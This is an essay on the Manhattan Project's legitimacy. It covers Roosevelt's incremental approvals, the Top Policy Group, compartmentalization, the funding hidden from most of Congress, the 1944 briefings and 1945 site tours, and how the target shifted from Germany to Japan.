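# Manhattan Project secrecy and the legitimacy of unilateral national weapons programs

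## The Manhattan Project and the question of its legitimacy

The Manhattan Project was the secret program in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942, and the government spent more than $2 billion on it. President Franklin Roosevelt approved it on the advice of a few officials and scientists. Only a handful of legislators knew what it was for, and most Americans first heard of it in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Historians still argue over whether those bombings were necessary. A separate question is whether the people who decided to build the bomb had the right to make that decision on behalf of everyone else.

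### From the Einstein letter to the Soviet test

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when struck by neutrons. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If unchecked, the reaction would cause an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and in August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write a warning to President Roosevelt. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, delivered it in October. According to *The Manhattan Project*, by the government historian F. G. Gosling (1999), Roosevelt worried about funding on the first day but was persuaded over breakfast the next. He set up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium, and Sachs recalled the aim as making sure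 "that the Nazis don't blow us up."

That was permission only to study the matter, and permission to build a weapon came in stages. By the autumn of 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the government's wartime research agency, took the finding to Roosevelt on October 9. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as he could but to stay within research and development. Production would need another presidential decision. Bush followed up with a written report in November (the Department's pages give two dates, November 9 and November 27). Roosevelt held it until January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, then returned it marked "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own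 safe.

In March 1942, Bush recommended handing the work to the War Department once production plants could start (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). He wrote that the country might be in a race, but admitted that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. Roosevelt answered within two days that the Army could have the project if Bush was certain that the Army had provided for "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). On June 17 Roosevelt initialed a detailed plan for expansion, and on December 28 he approved full-scale plants at a cost of about $500 million.

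Accounts differ on when the United States decided to build the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, dates the decision to mid-1942, because several warring powers had research programs but only the United States turned its research into production. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* holds that no single decision created the project, and treats the December 1942 approval as almost inevitable after the commitments made that January. If the Department is right, nobody ever considered the whole project at once with a real option of refusing it.

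The papers also leave unclear what Roosevelt thought he was choosing. The June 1942 report covered plants and organization at length and predicted an explosion equal to several thousand tons of TNT, but Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, did not say whether the weapon was meant to deter Germany, be demonstrated, or be dropped on someone. Roosevelt kept no diary and rarely explained himself. Wellerstein adds that Bush would bring the President an idea, get his signature, and afterwards present the idea as Roosevelt's own, since colleagues who might argue with Bush would not argue with the President.

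The Army's Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan District to do the work and put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge. He oversaw three main sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plants separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a fast chain reaction, from the common form. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors made plutonium, an artificial element that serves the same purpose. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs and set one off in the desert in July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Harry Truman, president since Roosevelt's death that April, let the attacks on Japan go ahead on the advice of a small circle of officials. Gosling judges that the German program, which had prompted the project, was little nearer a weapon at the end of the war than at its start. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima.

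| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| October 11–12, 1939 | Sachs presents it; Roosevelt agrees to a study |
| October 9, 1941 | Roosevelt allows research and reserves the decision on production |
| January 19, 1942 | Roosevelt returns Bush's report marked "OK" |
| March 11, 1942 | Roosevelt accepts Army control on condition of "absolute secrecy" |
| June 17, 1942 | Roosevelt approves the plan for production |
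| August 13, 1942 | The Army formally establishes the Manhattan District |
| September 17, 1942 | Groves takes charge |
| December 28, 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
| May 1, 1943 | The Army takes over the research contracts from OSRD |
| April 12, 1945 | Roosevelt dies; Truman becomes president |
| July 16, 1945 | Trinity test |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
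| August 29, 1949 | First Soviet test |

### The top policy group

Roosevelt also decided who could discuss what the bomb was for. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) recalled that the President appointed a committee in the fall of 1941 to advise him on policy. Its members were Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vice President Henry Wallace, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. Officials came to call it the Top Policy Group. Wallace was its only elected member. Bush's letter of March 1942 confirms that considerations of general policy and international relations stayed, "for the present," with those five men.

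The group did not always meet in full. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth's account, which the government published after the bombings, describes the meeting of December 16, 1941, at which the group approved Bush's plans for reorganizing the work. Wallace, Stimson, Bush and the budget director attended, but Marshall and Conant were absent. Those present understood that relations with other countries were a matter for the President, so even fewer people had a say on that subject.

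In September 1942 the group put a Military Policy Committee in charge of the project, which in practice meant Bush, Conant, an Army general, a Navy admiral and Groves. Bush recalled many years later that when he asked whether the Secretary of the Navy should join the discussions, Roosevelt gave one of his strange smiles and said, "No, I guess not, not now."

Wallace had sat in the group as vice president, but Roosevelt, whose health was failing, never told Truman about the bomb after Truman took over that office in January 1945. Smyth writes that Truman already knew of the project as a senator and was fully briefed "immediately after his inauguration." According to the files, however, Truman had tried to audit the project as a senator but did not learn its secret, and Groves's memorandum of his meeting with the new President is dated April 25, thirteen days after Truman took office.

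The project's leaders also kept the program secret from Congress. According to Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*, they reasoned that Germany probably could not stop the program if it found out, whereas Congress could, by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. That motive has little to do with keeping secrets from an enemy.

### Compartmentalization

Groves's officers compartmentalized information among the workers and officials on the bomb project, as civilian research agencies had done since 1940. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army's Manhattan District adopted two rules. An employee had to need a piece of classified information to do the job, and could then have only as much of it as the job required. The Army applied these rules to nearly everything. Planners broke up the blueprints of the production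 plants so that no one person could work out the purpose of the whole. Buyers specified that a piece of equipment must not be manufactured and assembled in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

The project restricted communication even between its own laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, drew up an agreement naming the individuals who could exchange data between Chicago and Los Alamos. It barred some subjects altogether, including production reactors, weapons and schedules. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and learned only what their own work required. Senior scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

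Many people inside the project complained about compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon quit Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back." Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, though he was one of its fiercest critics and the figure can't be verified. The policy also failed to prevent leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations, a count taken from the Army's declassified history. The Army attributed most leaks to carelessness or ignorance, and its investigators found no German espionage. The spies who succeeded worked for the Soviet Union, an ally, and got some of their best material from Los Alamos, where the Army had concentrated the secrets.

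All of these are complaints that the secrecy slowed the work or failed to keep the secret. In a post on Restricted Data that sorts the stock stories people tell about the project's secrecy, Wellerstein lists another complaint, that secrecy is undemocratic because it cuts the public out of decisions such as the use of the bomb. Compartmentalization matters to that complaint because a worker with a red badge at Oak Ridge could not object to building an atomic bomb when he did not know he was building one.

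### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is the right of a body to decide for others. Roosevelt had the power to start the Manhattan Project, and the project succeeded, but neither fact settles whether he and his advisers had the right to commit everyone else to it.

An everyday example makes these things easier to distinguish. Suppose the heating fails in an apartment building in October. The manager talks to two members of the owners' board and orders a large propane tank for the basement. He tells everyone else that plumbers are fixing the pipes, because he expects a long quarrel if the owners find out. The building stays warm all winter.

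If the bylaws let a manager spend money in an emergency without a vote, he acted legally. He also acted effectively, because the heating works. Storing propane under sleeping families might still be wrong. An owner who concedes that the choice was legal, effective and right, and that the tank is safe, can still object that it was not for the manager and two board members to make.

The bomb's legitimacy is likewise a separate question from its legality, effectiveness and morality. Whether a president at war may order a new weapon and classify it is a legal question for lawyers to settle from the Constitution and the statutes. The project was effective by its own forecasts. Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the Trinity test took place about two weeks after that period ended. The morality of bombing cities depends on the deliberate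 killing of civilians. If Congress had debated the matter for a month and voted for the attack on Hiroshima, just as many people would have died there. Someone can believe that the bombing saved lives overall and also that too few people had a say in building the weapon.

People defend the legitimacy of a decision on two grounds. *Procedural legitimacy* depends on who authorized the decision, on what information, and under what checks. *Outcome legitimacy* depends on whether the decision turned out well for those it affected. The propane manager has a weak case on procedure and, by spring, a decent one on outcome.

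Defending the project by its outcome has two difficulties. The defense is only available afterwards, and in 1942 Roosevelt could not know how the war would end or that the German program would stall. It also depends on whose outcomes one counts. Groves (1945) set out the bomb's purpose that April in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, promising a quicker victory "with a saving in American lives and treasure" and a better chance of world peace. The first is a benefit to Americans, but the people affected also included the residents of Hiroshima and, before long, anyone living within range of a nuclear weapon.

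### Five questions to ask of a decision

Judging procedure takes something more specific than a feeling that too much was secret. Five questions cover most of it.

1. **Who authorized the decision, and did they know what they were approving?** A signature is worth little if the signer had no idea what was in the document. If the two board members thought that they were agreeing to "heating works," they did not authorize a propane tank.

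2. **Whom did the deciders leave out, and why?** The manager left out the other owners because they might have said no. Had he kept quiet to stop burglars from learning that the basement door would be open for a week, the same silence would deserve a different judgment.

3. **Could objections reach the deciders?** A plumber who distrusts the valve may be able to tell only his foreman, who wants to finish by Friday. The deciders may hear an objection and reject it, and the procedure can still be sound. It fails if the objection stops at the foreman, or arrives after the concrete has set.

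4. **Did the deciders consult people abroad who would bear the risk?** In the building, the counterpart is the house next door, which shares a wall with the basement. Its residents have no vote at the owners' meeting, so even a unanimous vote there would leave them unasked. National democracy has the same gap. A perfectly informed Congress would still have represented only Americans.

5. **Could anyone review the decision and reverse it?** At the spring meeting the owners can look at the accounts and dismiss the manager. By then the tank is under the floor and the loan is signed. Having someone entitled to review a decision is different from being able to undo it, and a program can lose the second while keeping the first.

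How much procedure one can fairly demand also depends on how much time there is. Political thinkers disagree about how far urgency excuses a lack of procedure. John Locke let a ruler act without law in an emergency, Immanuel Kant condemned policies that depend on concealment, and Robert Dahl distrusted rule by a qualified few. But whatever excuse urgency provides lasts only as long as the emergency. Roosevelt's advisers in 1942 feared a German bomb and had no evidence about how close it was. American investigators following the Allied armies through Europe began to dispel that fear in 1944, while most of the spending and nearly all of the decisions about use were still under way or yet to come. A justification that holds for the approval of June 1942 therefore need not hold for a choice made in the summer of 1945.

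## How the project was paid for without a debate in Congress

A president can order a weapon, but Article I of the Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." Congress therefore had to vote, under one heading or another, for every dollar that the Manhattan Project spent, and it did, though very few of its members knew what the money was for.

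### Money voted for other purposes

At a meeting on October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move fast on research and indicated that he would find the funds himself, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). He paid for the early work from discretionary funds, which a president may spend as he sees fit.

Bush wanted to keep the project out of the ordinary appropriations process, in which a committee in each house questions officials about their requests and then writes the spending bill. He told Roosevelt that having to defend a request there would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work. Wellerstein quotes the warning in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. He treats the discretionary funds as the beginning of the nuclear black budget, meaning public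 money spent under headings that hide its purpose from most legislators and the public.

When the Army took over, the project began drawing on money that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson about her archival research, describes officials taking money meant for the Corps and spending part of it on whatever Los Alamos needed. Edmondson doesn't know exactly how they did it. The appropriation's heading was not entirely false, since the Manhattan District belonged to the Corps and spent most of its money on construction. Wellerstein estimates that around 80 percent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford and 4 percent to Los Alamos. But a congressman voting for Army engineering in wartime would have been thinking of airfields and barracks, and an 1809 statute limited each appropriation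 to the purpose for which Congress had made it.

Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described the arrangement to Stimson in a memorandum of February 25, *Manhattan district* (War Department, 1945). Besides the Corps's money, the project used a fund called "expediting production," which Patterson supervised. When the Department wanted more, he and Marshall testified to a House subcommittee in closed session and off the record. They mentioned the project "in a general way" and explained that it was the reason for the large sums. Some members of Congress therefore knew that a big secret project existed, but not what it was.

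Groves applied his rule of compartmentalization to members of Congress as well as to his workers. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position." The people spending the money therefore decided how much the members of Congress overseeing them needed to know.

### The briefings of 1944

Project leaders could keep this up only while the Army's existing accounts covered the bills. Early in 1944 they estimated they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning that July, which they could not get without telling someone in Congress. The National Counterintelligence Center adds that they also had to start planning the project's postwar administration. Edmondson gives another reason for going to Congress, which is that officials feared the Germans might be moving faster. Project leaders went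 to Roosevelt, who told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

On February 18, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met in the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, with Rayburn, the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson went over the project's history and costs, Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. The congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing what it was for. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring."

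In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators: Alben Barkley, the majority leader; Wallace White, the minority leader; Elmer Thomas, who chaired the subcommittee on military appropriations; and Styles Bridges, its senior Republican. Marshall had another commitment, to Stimson's great disappointment, and the War Department's budget officer came in his place. Edmondson told Statecraft that one of the senators was invited by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting. By Stimson's account, the four senators promised to keep "absolute silence" and to prevent any public discussion.

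Congress then voted $800 million for the project in the Army's spending bill, under "expediting production." Edmondson read the floor debates of both houses. One senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with the military, but nobody asked about expediting production. She could not tell whether the leaders had prevented questions beforehand or whether nobody had noticed the phrase.

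Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. The introduction to the Statecraft interview gives eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. The National Counterintelligence Center lists the three representatives and four senators above, and neither source names an eighth. Seven is therefore the better figure for the official briefings, though a leader may have told someone else.

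If seven members of Congress knew, they made up 1.3 percent of the 531 members at the time; if eight did, they made up 1.5 percent. Between February and June only three members knew. In the House, Stimson briefed the party leaders but not the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, whose job was to examine the request. A year later Patterson was still suggesting that Stimson talk to the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees as well as the leaders he had already told.

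### From $400 million to $2 billion

When Roosevelt approved the expanded program, Bush guessed that it would cost $400 million and admitted that this was "a serious figure." Spending soon far exceeded that amount.

| Amount | What it covered | Source | Multiple of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Bush's estimate for the program | FAS | 1 |
| At least $600 million | Needs for fiscal year 1945 alone | National Counterintelligence Center | 1.5 |
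| $800 million | Voted in 1944 under "expediting production" | Statecraft | 2 |
| $1.2 billion | Spent by February 1945 | War Department | 3 |
| About $2 billion | Whole project | FAS | 5 |
| About $2.2 billion | Spent by the end of the war | Gosling | 5.5 |

The final bill was about four times even the $500 million that Roosevelt approved for the plants in December 1942. Nobody had built such plants before, so the overrun doesn't prove that Groves managed the work badly, but Wellerstein objects that secrecy hid it. In 1944 Congress voted the project twice as much in a single bill as Bush had expected the whole program to cost. An appropriations committee would normally ask why, but the members had never seen Bush's estimate and so had nothing to compare the request with.

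### The members who asked

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that looked for waste and profiteering in war production. In 1943 it came across a plant near Pasco, Washington, which was in fact the Hanford site, and asked the managers to testify. Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17 to ask him to leave it alone. *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) reports that Truman agreed before Stimson could explain. "You won't have to say another word to me," he said, and added that if Stimson thought the plant was all right, that was all he needed to know.

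The call may not have settled the matter. Patterson recalled that the Truman Committee once "made up its mind" to visit Pasco and that the War Department refused. Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship got the story withdrawn before it spread far. Truman's deference on the telephone is understandable in wartime, but it left the War Department vouching for itself to the committee that was supposed to check its contracts.

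Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He paid his own way to military sites to look for waste, and he grew suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Patterson talked him out of a visit around the end of 1943.

In February 1945 the War Department ran short of expediting production funds and asked a House subcommittee to let it transfer money from other accounts. In closed session, Patterson told the members that the project was highly secret, that the Department was pursuing it at the President's direction, and that it had cost $1.2 billion. He and his budget officer declined to answer several further questions, and the members raised no objection. Engel, who sat on a different subcommittee, was furious that the Department would give him no details. On February 24 Patterson and Groves met him in the office of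 John Taber of New York, another committee member.

Patterson described the meeting to Stimson in a War Department memorandum the next day. He had told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it. He had also scolded Engel for dictating a letter on the subject to a stenographer. Engel answered that his duty as a member of the Appropriations Committee was to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. If Patterson was telling the truth, he went to Congress for the money without being able to tell the members what it was for.

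The rest of the memorandum is about how to keep Engel quiet. The House was due to debate the bill on Wednesday, so Stimson had to decide by Tuesday night. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, housing, roads and the like, which he believed would "satisfy him for the time being." He also proposed that the congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the main sites. Stimson and Taber met with Engel and persuaded him not to object on the floor by promising that he could see some of the project's "outside installations."

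Engel's threat won a few members of Congress a tour of Oak Ridge. Stimson and Groves concluded that more members would start asking questions, and on April 10 they went to Oak Ridge to prepare, in the words of the time, "for future trouble with Congressmen." Roosevelt had approved a congressional tour, but he died two days later. Truman gave his consent in May. Rayburn helped to pick five members of the House Appropriations Committee: Clarence Cannon, who chaired it, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. Groves guided them around Oak Ridge for two days, and they went home ready to support the next year's budget. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought of Oak Ridge, and told Statecraft that some of what Groves said at the time should be treated with skepticism. No group of senators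 toured the plants until after Japan surrendered.

The seven leaders and five visitors made twelve members, or 2.3 percent of Congress, who had either heard the full briefing or seen a plant before Hiroshima. Engel complained about waste, and he could hardly have complained about anything else. A member who doesn't know that a factory makes material for a bomb can ask whether the workers' houses cost too much, but not whether the United States should have the bomb.

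### Why the courts have not stepped in

The Constitution requires Congress to approve government spending in advance. The same clause requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its receipts and spending "from time to time."

After 1944 the War Department had a fair legal case that Congress had approved the spending, because Congress had passed a law and "expediting production" was broad enough to cover almost any war plant. The Department's earlier use of the Corps's money is more doubtful. Its case that it had met the requirement for a public account was weaker still, because nobody could learn of a bomb from a total for expediting production. But the wording of the clause leaves some room. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, George Mason wanted the government to publish its accounts every year, and James Madison proposed "from time to time" instead, to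 give the legislature some discretion.

Congress used that discretion early. In 1790 it gave President Washington a fund for dealings with foreign countries and let him withhold some of the details. Unlike the members in 1944, those in 1790 knew they were voting for a secret fund.

Citizens have so far been unable to get the courts to rule on whether a secret budget violates the Constitution. William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, sued to make the government publish the spending of the Central Intelligence Agency, which a 1949 statute allows to account for some of its money on its director's certificate alone. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court dismissed his case by five votes to four without deciding whether the secrecy was lawful. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that Richardson lacked standing to sue because he had no concrete injury of his own, only a grievance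 he shared with the whole public. Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could ever bring such a case, and took this as support for the view that the Constitution leaves the subject to Congress and, in the end, to the voters. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington went further and held that the Constitution's accounts clause leaves the disclosure of intelligence spending to Congress and the President.

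Burger's remedy doesn't work well for a program like the Manhattan Project, because voters can't punish a representative over spending they have never heard of. Almost no representatives knew about the project in 1944 either. A taxpayer who learned about Oak Ridge that year would have done no better in court than Richardson, because in 1923 the Supreme Court had barred most taxpayer suits over federal spending.

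The government kept using this method after the war. Edmondson told Statecraft that the journalist Tim Weiner, in his book *Blank Check*, calls the 1944 line for expediting production the first black budget. In his account it covered one project, and during the Cold War the practice spread to many activities and budget headings. Wellerstein traces the practice back further, to Roosevelt's discretionary funds. Either way, officials later made routine what Roosevelt's advisers had justified by a particular emergency. Edmondson notes that some CIA activities are still left out of the spending bills or disguised in them.

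### Who found out anyway

Project leaders justified keeping Congress ignorant by the need to keep the enemy ignorant, so it matters how well the secrecy worked. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary, and the press mostly cooperated, but some information got out. Late that year several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's Selective Service on the secret production at Oak Ridge of a weapon that might end the war.

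Army investigators also followed up some odd leads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed them in 1943 by preaching about the energy locked in uranium-235 and contrasting it with the greater power of God. The agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Besides the 1,500 leak cases, the Army's official history records corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material and about 200 cases of suspected sabotage, none of which investigators definitely traced to an enemy agent.

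In his FAS essay, Wellerstein argues that Germany and Japan didn't know about the project mostly because they had very little ability to gather intelligence inside the United States. They also missed several prominent leaks.

The Soviet Union had much more success spying on the project. By February 1943 American counterintelligence agents knew that the Russians were getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, where physicists worked on separating uranium. By April 1944 a Soviet agent who was a trained engineer had obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and passed it to the Soviet consulate in New York. The Soviet sources at Los Alamos included David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, and Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with the British team. The Army's agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos only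 after the war, and the British arrested Fuchs in 1950. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, in which officials still believed that their quick action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information."

Soviet officials were receiving reports on the project at least a year before the Speaker of the House heard about it. The comparison is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that telling Congress would have been safe. If Rayburn's account to a historian is accurate, one of the seven briefed members gave the secret away to a reporter. Rayburn said he came upon the two talking and could tell from the member's guilty face what he had done. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

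### Whether seven leaders could consent for Congress

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that Congress consented in the only way the war allowed. Stimson went to the elected leaders of both houses, four Democrats and three Republicans, and any of them could have refused. Most other members accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and necessary, as they did with much else during the war. Congress did not debate the plan for the Normandy landings either, and few people would say Eisenhower lacked the authority to carry them out. Rayburn's story about the reporter suggests that a briefing for all 531 members would have reached the newspapers within days.

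But the seven leaders could not consult their staff, their colleagues, their constituents, or a physicist outside the project. Everything they knew about the bomb came from the people asking for the money, and they had to understand it and respond in a single meeting. Construction of the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford had begun the previous year, so a refusal would have meant abandoning them in the middle of a war.

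The comparison with Normandy is also weaker than it looks. Congress had declared war on Germany knowing that American troops would have to fight there, and the generals were working out how. It had never voted for an atomic weapon, even in general terms. Members who trusted their leaders on the funds for expediting production didn't know there was a policy to build one, so they weren't delegating the details of a policy they had approved.

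Patterson and Marshall were already testifying to the House subcommittee on military appropriations in closed session and off the record. As a middle course, they could have told its members what the project was. This would have added some risk of a leak, but it would have let the people who wrote the bill question the request. Instead, two years after Roosevelt had approved the project, Stimson asked seven congressional leaders to approve the money and keep quiet about it.

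## Who decided to use the bomb, and who was asked

Roosevelt's advisers had argued for the Manhattan Project as a race against Germany. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, and the United States dropped it on Japan. Groves had reported in April 1945 that Japan had no prospect of building a bomb during the war. Officials shifted the intended target from Germany to Japan over about two years, and it is hard to identify a day on which anyone made that decision.

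### From Germany to Japan

American officials discussed bombing Japan before they had evidence that Germany had no bomb. On May 5, 1943, the Military Policy Committee talked about where to use the first one. According to Groves's notes, the members mostly favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific, though one general suggested Tokyo. They wanted deep water under the target so that a dud would be hard to salvage, and they thought the Japanese would learn less from a dud than the Germans would. The weapon was still two years away, and the committee made no decision.

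Roosevelt was no more definite about whether or where to use the bomb. In September 1944 he and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialed a short secret memorandum. It stated that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese," who should be warned that the bombing would go on until they surrendered. It did not mention Germany. A few days later, by Bush's account, Roosevelt asked him whether the United States should actually use the bomb on Japan or only test it at home and threaten to use it. Bush thought they could put the question off. According to Groves's memoirs, Roosevelt told him at the end of December, during the German counterattack in Belgium, that if the war in Europe was still going on when the first bombs were ready, he wanted to be able to drop them on Germany. That is hard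 to reconcile with the assurance Groves gave Stimson four months after the conversation, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan."

Meanwhile the Army Air Forces had formed a special bomber unit, the 509th Composite Group. By late February 1945 the high command had chosen the Pacific island of Tinian as its base, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents. By April the first crews were about to leave. From then on, Japan would remain the target unless someone intervened.

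During the same months, evidence grew that Germany had no bomb. Groves had sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far German physicists had got. Its scientific head, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Groves wanted more proof, because the Germans had taken 1,200 tons of partly processed uranium from Belgium and he had counted 29 laboratories and 31 companies at work on the subject. In his report of April 23, 1945, he wrote that American forces had just captured about 1,100 tons of the missing uranium, and that there no longer seemed to be any possibility of a German atomic bomb in that war. So even by Groves's cautious standard, the original reason for the project had disappeared fifteen weeks before Hiroshima.

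Joseph Rotblat was the one scientist who left the project because Germany had given up on a bomb. A Polish physicist, he had come to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. In a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he explained that he had joined only because he feared a German bomb and thought the threat of retaliation might deter Hitler from using it. When James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to go home. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he was allowed to leave only if he kept his reasons from his colleagues, who heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve.

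Rotblat also recalled hearing Groves remark at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat wrote down this memory forty years later, but Groves testified to something similar in 1954. He said that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis, which neither Congress nor most of his scientists had agreed to.

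### What Truman was told

Stimson and Groves gave Truman a full briefing on the bomb on April 25, 1945. Groves went in by a back door so that reporters would not see him. Stimson brought a paper that began with the prediction that within four months the United States would very probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history," one bomb of which could destroy a whole city. Most of the rest of the paper concerned relations with other countries after the war.

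Groves brought his report of April 23. Its sixteen sections covered subjects including uranium separation, patents, ore contracts and the deal with Britain. Truman could have learned from it that the project had spent $1.49 billion by the end of March, and that the members of Congress who knew of the project were the same seven whom Stimson and Bush had briefed. The few paragraphs on military operations included a forecast that a uranium bomb should be ready around August 1 and that plutonium bombs might follow every ten days from late August.

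Neither man asked Truman whether to use the bomb. Groves described an existing plan, with a trained bomber group and a target country, and noted afterwards that the new President agreed the project was necessary. Truman was hearing all of this for the first time, from people who had been running the project for three years.

### The Interim Committee

Groves's report also included a proposal from George Harrison, Stimson's special assistant, for a select committee to advise the government on atomic energy once full secrecy ended. Stimson set up the eight-member committee in May with Truman's approval and called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body.

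| Member | Position in May 1945 |
|---|---|
| Henry Stimson (chairman) | Secretary of War |
| George Harrison | Stimson's special assistant; president of the New York Life Insurance Company |
| James Byrnes | Truman's personal representative; former senator and Supreme Court justice |
| Ralph Bard | Under Secretary of the Navy |
| William Clayton | Assistant Secretary of State |
| Vannevar Bush | Head of OSRD |
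| James Conant | President of Harvard; Bush's deputy |
| Karl Compton | President of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |

None of the eight held elected office. Four physicists with senior posts in the project advised them as a Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother.

The Interim Committee's official task, as the Nuclear Museum quotes it, was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to recommend postwar research, controls and legislation. The task did not cover whether to use the bomb on Japan. A Target Committee of officers and scientists under Groves was already working on how to use it, and had begun discussing cities in late April, before the Interim Committee first met on May 9. By mid-May the Target Committee was looking for "a large urban area of more than three miles diameter."

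The use of the bomb still came up at the meeting of May 31. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. They agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses." The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the factory made the target military while the houses held the workers' families.

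Two days before that meeting, Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, suggested to Stimson's assistant secretary, John McCloy, that the United States first bomb a purely military target, such as a naval base, and warn people to leave any industrial area before bombing it. He worried about the "opprobrium" that would follow if the country used such a force carelessly. The committee decided the opposite on both points.

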